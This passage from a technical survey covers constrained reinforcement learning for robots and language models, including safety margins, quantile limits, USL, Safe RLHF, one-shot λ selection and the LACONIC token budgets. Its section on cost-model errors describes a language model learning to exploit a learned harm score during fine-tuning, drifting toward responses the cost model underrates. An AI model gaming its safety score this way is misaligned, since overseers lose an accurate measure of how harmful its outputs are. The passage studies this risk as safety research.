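It is unclear whether the first assumption holds. In the main text, Spoor and colleagues treat the spread as variation between their ten seeds, and warn that individual runs can violate the limit even when a method does well on average. But the captions of two supplementary charts of the same results describe the standard deviation over the last 5% of training steps. If the captions are right, ±8.39 measures how much the cost swings over time, and the calculation applies to the moment training stops. If the researchers also averaged the ten runs before measuring the swing, the cost in each run probably swings by more than 8.39, because swings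 in different runs partly cancel.

The normal distribution is a rough assumption too. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 25, the PID agents had an average cost of 16.8 with a spread of ±28.3. A normal distribution would put more than a quarter of those runs below zero, but cost can't be negative. If the spread is between runs, a few very bad runs are a more likely explanation. For example, nine runs with a cost of about 7 and one with a cost of about 100 would fit these figures. A margin calculated from the standard deviation would then lower the target for every run to correct a fault in one.

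Testing the finished agents is often a better use of resources than adding a safety margin. If half of the runs on Button meet the limit, a designer who trains four agents has a 94% chance of getting at least one that does. If costs are normally distributed, the runs that meet the limit have an average cost of about 18. If their returns lie on the same straight line, they average about a fifth less than 5.41, compared with a third less for the safety margin. This approach takes up to four times as much training.

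She also has to test the chosen agent on new episodes. An agent can look safe because its test episodes happened to be easy, and choosing the agent with the lowest measured cost makes this more likely. In the earlier example, where an average over 20 episodes was typically off by 9, testing on 400 episodes would reduce the typical error to 2.

### Bad episodes behind a good average

A margin of this kind protects against a bad training run, but it does not limit the cost of a single episode. Because costs cannot be negative, the share of episodes that cost at least x cannot exceed the average cost divided by x. To guarantee through the average alone that no more than 10% of episodes cost 25 or more, the designer needs an average of 2.5 or less. This is far stricter than most policies require, because it allows for the worst possible spread of costs, so a direct limit on high-cost episodes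 is more precise.

In the example of the robot with three routes, the return given up to meet the limit depends on how the limit is worded. Route B has a return of 18 and a cost of 10, and route C has a return of 22 and a cost of 40.

| Requirement | Share of episodes on route C | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | 50% | 20.0 |
| At most 10% of episodes above 25 | 10% | 18.4 |
| Average of the worst 10% of episodes at most 25 | 5% | 18.2 |
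| Every episode at most 25 | 0% | 18.0 |

The robot takes route B in the remaining episodes. Moving from the average limit to the 10% rule, which is a quantile limit, lowers the return by 8%. Ruling out every bad episode after that lowers it by only another 0.4. However, the 10% rule does not limit how bad the worst episodes are. If route C had a cost of 4,000 instead of 40, the robot could still take it in a tenth of episodes. Under a limit on the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, the robot could hardly ever take that route.

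The price was similar for the agents that Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained on CarGoal1, at about a tenth of the return.

SHAPO aims at rare bad outcomes without changing the constraint. Mani and colleagues work out its effect for a simple policy that draws each action from a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary gradient responds to an action in proportion to its distance from the centre. SHAPO moves the centre by a small amount ρ in the direction that makes the outcome worse, which changes the response to an action at distance a to

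(a − ρ)·exp((a² − (a − ρ)²)/2) if the action was bad
(a + ρ)·exp((a² − (a + ρ)²)/2) if the action was good

For a rare action with a = 3 and ρ = 0.1, the ordinary response is 3. SHAPO raises it to 3.9 if the action turned out badly and lowers it to 2.3 if it turned out well, so the agent learns more from a rare accident and less from a rare success.

Mani and colleagues compared the spread of episode costs for the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2d. Each fall counts as one violation and ends the episode, so an episode's cost can only be 0 or 1. SHAPO reduced the 95th percentile of episode cost on Ant. On Walker2d the 95th percentile stayed near one, so they reported a reduction at the 80th percentile instead. A lower percentile here means that falls became less frequent. These results don't show how SHAPO would affect an agent that can accumulate a cost of 100 in one episode.

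### Long stays in danger

Even the total cost of a single episode does not show how long each contact with a hazard lasts. If the hazard is a hot surface or a patch of radiation, one stay of 25 steps is probably much worse than 25 separate contacts of one step each.

A limit on expected future cost at every state can separate the long stay from the brief contacts. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of limit in their 2022 comparison. At each step, the agent's discounted future cost must stay below a threshold, however little cost it has accumulated so far. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot about to begin the 25-step stay has a future cost of about 22. A robot that briefly touches a hazard every 40 steps never has a future cost much above 3. A threshold of 5 would therefore rule out the long stay and allow the brief contacts.

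The threshold also limits the risk at each future step. If the expected discounted cost is at most 0.1 and each unsafe step costs 1, the chance of being unsafe t steps ahead is at most 0.1/0.99^t. This bound is 10% for the present step and 27% at 100 steps ahead. After about 230 steps it exceeds 100% and is no longer informative. Zhang and colleagues use a threshold of 0.1 on all their tasks.

They enforce it in two stages with a method called Unrolling Safety Layer (USL). The first stage trains the policy with a penalty that applies only when predicted future cost is above the threshold, much like P3O. In the second, USL makes up to 20 small corrections to each action the policy proposes, stopping once the predicted cost is low enough. On the four-legged robot's speed-limit task, 5.1% of steps were unsafe with the penalty alone and 39% with the corrections alone. With both, 0.6% were unsafe,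 which is still several times what the threshold allows.

On the speed-limit task, USL's return was 30% lower than that of an unconstrained agent, which broke the limit in 95% of its steps. On the pole-balancing task, its return was 4% lower, and it eliminated unsafe steps, which had been 13% of the total. In simulated driving, its return was 9% lower, and unsafe steps fell from 3.8% to 0.9%. As in the Safety-Gymnasium results, obeying a speed limit reduces return substantially because the reward is for speed.

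On the speed-limit task, the ordinary Lagrangian agents earned 7% less return than USL and took more unsafe steps, at 27% of their total. USL therefore held the robot more tightly to the limit on this task without sacrificing return relative to the Lagrangian method. However, USL takes about five times as long to choose each action, and its corrections depend on a learned prediction of future cost, so they cannot prevent a danger that the prediction misses.

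## Constrained training of language models

When the agent is a language model, the cost is often a score from another neural network, because no sensor can count harmful sentences the way a program can count a robot's collisions. The language model can learn to exploit that score during training.

The same formulas apply to language models, where the policy is the model, each action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a separate network called a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Training then adjusts the language model to produce responses with high scores.

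### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a cost model for harm. Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each one safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations. The cost model learned from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so a cost of zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe. For a response with cost C, the predicted probability of an unsafe label is 1/(1 + e^(−C)), which is 50% at a cost of zero and about 5% at −3.

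Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to enforce and limited the average cost instead. Because costs can be negative, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If 80% of responses have a cost of −5 and the rest have a cost of 5, the average is −3, even though a fifth of the responses are almost certainly harmful.

Between batches, their program updates λ on a logarithmic scale, using a moving average of the cost:

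log λ ← log λ + α·λ·(average cost − d)

This keeps λ positive, but a small λ grows slowly. With α = 0.04 and a cost 2 over the limit, one update raises λ from 1 to 1.083, but from 0.1 to only 0.1008. The plain gradient update would add 0.08 in both cases.

The objective also includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's response probabilities have moved from those of the model it started from. With Dai and colleagues' settings, the reinforcement learning part of the objective is

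(reward − λ·cost)/(1 + λ) − 0.05·KL

Raising λ shrinks the weight on reward but leaves the weight on the KL divergence unchanged. Relative to reward, the KL penalty is four times as heavy at λ = 3 as at λ = 0, so a high λ also keeps the model closer to its starting point. Training also includes a term for reproducing example responses from an instruction-following dataset, and the weight of this term does not depend on λ.

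Dai and colleagues applied the method in three rounds, starting with Alpaca-7B. In each round they collected new annotations, retrained the reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the language model. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful responses.

| Round | Cost limit | Starting λ | Safety labels the cost model predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
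| 1 | 0 | 1 | 95.6% |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 84.5% |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 85.9% |

Annotators judged 53.1% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's, and rated the final model more helpful. The constraint may still have reduced helpfulness. Each round also added new data and more training, and a model trained on the same data without the constraint might have been even more helpful.

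To test whether λ needs to change during training, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights on cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 5 or more improved safety at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF. They take these results as evidence for adjusting λ automatically.

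### A smoother frontier

In theory, a fixed multiplier should work better here than it did for the robot with three routes, because of the KL penalty. If β is the weight on the KL divergence, the best policy for a given λ is

π(y|x) ∝ π_start(y|x) · exp((reward − λ·cost)/β)

where x is the prompt, y is a response and π_start is the starting model. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a harmful answer, with reward 2 and cost 1, or to refuse, with reward 0 and cost −1. With β = 1, the best policy changes gradually as λ grows:

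| λ | Share of harmful answers | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 27% | −0.46 |

Without the KL penalty, the average cost would jump from 1 to −1 at λ = 1, and no λ would have a policy in between as its only best policy. The penalty gives each λ exactly one best policy, and each average cost between the two extremes corresponds to a different λ.

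A fixed weight could therefore have matched Safe RLHF's limit if training had found the best policy for that weight. The right weight may have fallen between the seven values that Dai and colleagues tried. Alternatively, changing λ during training may have helped the model learn, as it seemed to help the running robots.

### Computing λ before fine-tuning

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use this formula to find λ without training the language model repeatedly. They generate 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts with the starting model and score them with the reward and cost models. They then choose the λ that minimises

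D(λ) = β · E_x[ log E_y[ exp((reward − λ(cost − d))/β) ] ]

where E_x averages over prompts and E_y over the starting model's responses. D(λ) is the largest value of the KL-penalised Lagrangian for that λ. It is convex, so a standard optimiser can find its minimum. In the example of answering or refusing, with d = 0, D(λ) is log(½e^(2−λ) + ½e^λ), which is lowest at λ = 1.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tune the model once, with λ fixed, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a reinforcement learning loop. In the version with separate reward and cost models, a program labels the pairs according to reward − λ·cost.

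One experiment tested eight targets for how much safer than Alpaca-7B the model should become, from −1.4 to 5.4 on the cost model's scale. The fine-tuned models came close to the predicted improvements and nearly met the targets. But the same cost model guided training and measured the result, so the experiment could not reveal the cost model's errors.

Huang and colleagues plotted helpfulness against safety and found that a larger λ generally gave a safer but less helpful model. With GPT-4 as the judge, their models were safer at any given level of helpfulness than models from the earlier methods they tested, including Safe RLHF's first-round model. This weakens the case for changing λ during training, although their method and Safe RLHF also use different training algorithms.

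The stored scores can be reused for any number of limits. In principle, one could also use them to predict the reward at each λ, and so estimate the whole frontier before any fine-tuning. But the estimate would depend on which responses the starting model happened to produce. Huang and colleagues found that with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the computed λ was too large, especially for strict targets. This is probably because a small sample misses the rare responses that are both safe and helpful.

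In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) trained Alpaca-7B with λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 and 4, then continued training the λ = 2 model while updating λ automatically. This improved the model significantly in less than an hour. However, the continued run also used a cost model, which the fixed-λ runs did not, so the improvement may not come from changing λ.

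### When the cost model is wrong

Dai and colleagues' cost models predicted about 85% of safety labels correctly in the last two rounds. An error rate of about one in seven is too high to confirm that only 2.5% of responses are harmful, so the human judgements are much stronger evidence.

Fine-tuning can make the cost model's errors worse. Suppose the cost model is correct on all but one in 10,000 of the starting model's responses, which it scores 10 too low. Its root-mean-square error before fine-tuning is only 0.1. If fine-tuning makes such responses 1,000 times as common, they make up a tenth of all responses, and the true average cost is 1 higher than the measured one. Training tends to favour these responses because the cost model makes them look better than they are.

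The KL penalty limits this movement, but not necessarily by much. Huang and colleagues used β = 0.1 in some experiments. At that value, if one response's penalised reward is 0.7 higher than another's, the best policy multiplies the starting model's ratio of their probabilities by about 1,100. Their targets for safety alone went up to 5.4. They prove that the violation of a safety target is at most proportional to the cost model's error, but they measure that error on the starting model's responses. A small error there is less reassuring if fine-tuning changes the responses a lot.

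Collecting new annotations in each round, as Dai and colleagues did, lets the cost model learn from responses that exploited its earlier errors. It does not remove errors in the annotations themselves, and the annotators in that study agreed with each other on safety only 66.5% of the time.

Several later papers seek stronger guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence for two algorithms that learn from human feedback without fitting a reward model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy used during training to meet the harm limits,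 including the altered policies the algorithm tries out to collect feedback.

### Budgets for tokens and other resources

A program can count tokens exactly, so a limit on response length avoids the problem of a faulty cost model. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained language models to solve maths problems within an average token budget B. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A gradient update adjusts the Lagrange multiplier λ after each batch.

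The ordinary Lagrangian penalty, which applies to every token, made the model collapse early in training into extremely short, useless answers. One likely reason is the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains two wrong answers of 500 and 1,000 tokens, their final scores are +1 and −1 for any positive λ. When all the answers in a group are wrong, or all are correct, even a tiny λ therefore pushes the model towards shorter answers as strongly as a large one.

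Liu and colleagues instead charge each answer only for its tokens above the budget:

cost = max(0, (length − B)/B)

With a budget of 1,500, both wrong answers now have zero cost. Liu and colleagues also cap λ so that a long correct answer always scores higher than a short wrong one. With a budget of 1,000 and a maximum length of 4,000, a correct answer can have a cost of up to 3, so λ must be below 1/3.

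Other researchers set up similar problems for systems that search or call a language model repeatedly:

- *CLAUSE* (2025) trains an agent that searches a graph of facts under separate limits on graph connections, delay and tokens. Each limit has its own λ.
- *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) trains a router under a budget for reasoning tokens. Like Safe RLHF, it updates λ on a logarithmic scale, and it makes no claim that training converges to the constrained optimum.
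- *Small RL Controller, Large Language Model* (2026) trains a controller that decides how many answers a language model should generate. It uses fixed penalties and leaves training under set budgets to future work.
- *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) reverses the problem by minimising length while keeping accuracy above a threshold.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) addresses agents whose budget is set only at test time, much as CCPO did for robots.

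### Accuracy at four token budgets

Liu and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters, for 300 steps at each of four budgets. The table gives its accuracy and token use, averaged over four sets of test problems. The set from AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, is the hardest of the four for most humans and has only 30 questions.

| Token budget | Average accuracy | Average tokens used | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
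|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.06% | 5,176 | 38.75% |
| 2,000 | 50.28% | 2,462 | 34.79% |
| 1,750 | 49.11% | 2,410 | 31.21% |
| 1,500 | 48.33% | 2,119 | 29.58% |
| 1,000 | 47.05% | 1,643 | 28.12% |

All four models exceeded their token budgets on the test problems, by 23% at the loosest budget and 64% at the tightest. Liu and colleagues report that average length stayed near the budget during training, so the excess probably arises because the test set has a different mix of problems. Training enforces a token budget, like a robot's cost limit, only in the situations it covers.

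At first sight, the curve is flat and then steeper, like the one for the robot task Circle. From the starting model to the 2,000-token budget, accuracy falls by 0.03 percentage points per 100 tokens saved. Between the 2,000-token and 1,000-token budgets, it falls by 0.39 points per 100 tokens, about 14 times as fast.

Even the steeper part is gentle compared with PPO-Lagrangian's results on Goal, Button and Push. The model used 33% fewer tokens and lost 6% of its accuracy. Leaving a third of the questions unanswered would have saved as many tokens but lost a third of the accuracy. A language model may lose less performance under tight limits because it can already do the task when constrained training begins, whereas Doggo had to learn to walk under a penalty.

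The apparent bend depends on the starting model, which had no further training. When Liu and colleagues trained it with GRPO and no budget, it scored 48.40% with 3,484 tokens, worse on both measures than the model trained with a 2,000-token budget. As with PPO on PointPush1, the unconstrained run must have fallen short of the optimum. One possible cause is that training capped answers at about 4,000 tokens.

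The frontier has no clear bend among the four budgets. Choosing at random between the 2,000-token and 1,000-token models for each question would give an accuracy of 50.07% at 2,410 tokens and 48.93% at 2,119 tokens. The models trained for the two middle budgets scored 0.96 and 0.60 points lower. These differences could easily be noise. Most of the drop in accuracy between the 2,000-token and 1,750-token budgets comes from AIME, where the difference is about one question out of 30.

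The average also doesn't show how much the loss depends on difficulty. Between the loosest and tightest budgets, the model lost 19% of its accuracy on AIME but only 2% on MATH, which is easier. A test with more hard questions would produce a steeper curve.

The choice of method matters about as much as the budget. L1-Max, an earlier method for controlling length, scored 45.42% with 2,231 tokens, while LACONIC with a budget of 1,500 scored 48.33% with fewer tokens. This 2.9-point gap is nearly as large as the 3.2 points lost across all four budgets. Liu and colleagues also trained a second model, DeepSeek-1.5B, with a budget of 1,500. It used 71% fewer tokens than before training and lost 2.1 points of accuracy, but they tested only one budget, so the result doesn't show how the model's accuracy changes with the budget.

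These results are too few to tell whether the reward–cost frontiers of language models generally have a flat stretch followed by a steep one. A sweep as large as the one Spoor and colleagues ran for robots would be very expensive with language models, and limits on harm may also require new human annotations.

When the cost is harm, the frontier's shape also depends on the cost model's units. On Dai and colleagues' scale, lowering a response's cost from 0 to −3 reduces its predicted chance of being unsafe by 45 percentage points, but lowering it from −3 to −6 reduces that chance by only 4.5 more. A curve that looks straight when plotted against the cost score could therefore bend sharply when plotted against the share of harmful responses, which a designer is more likely to care about.
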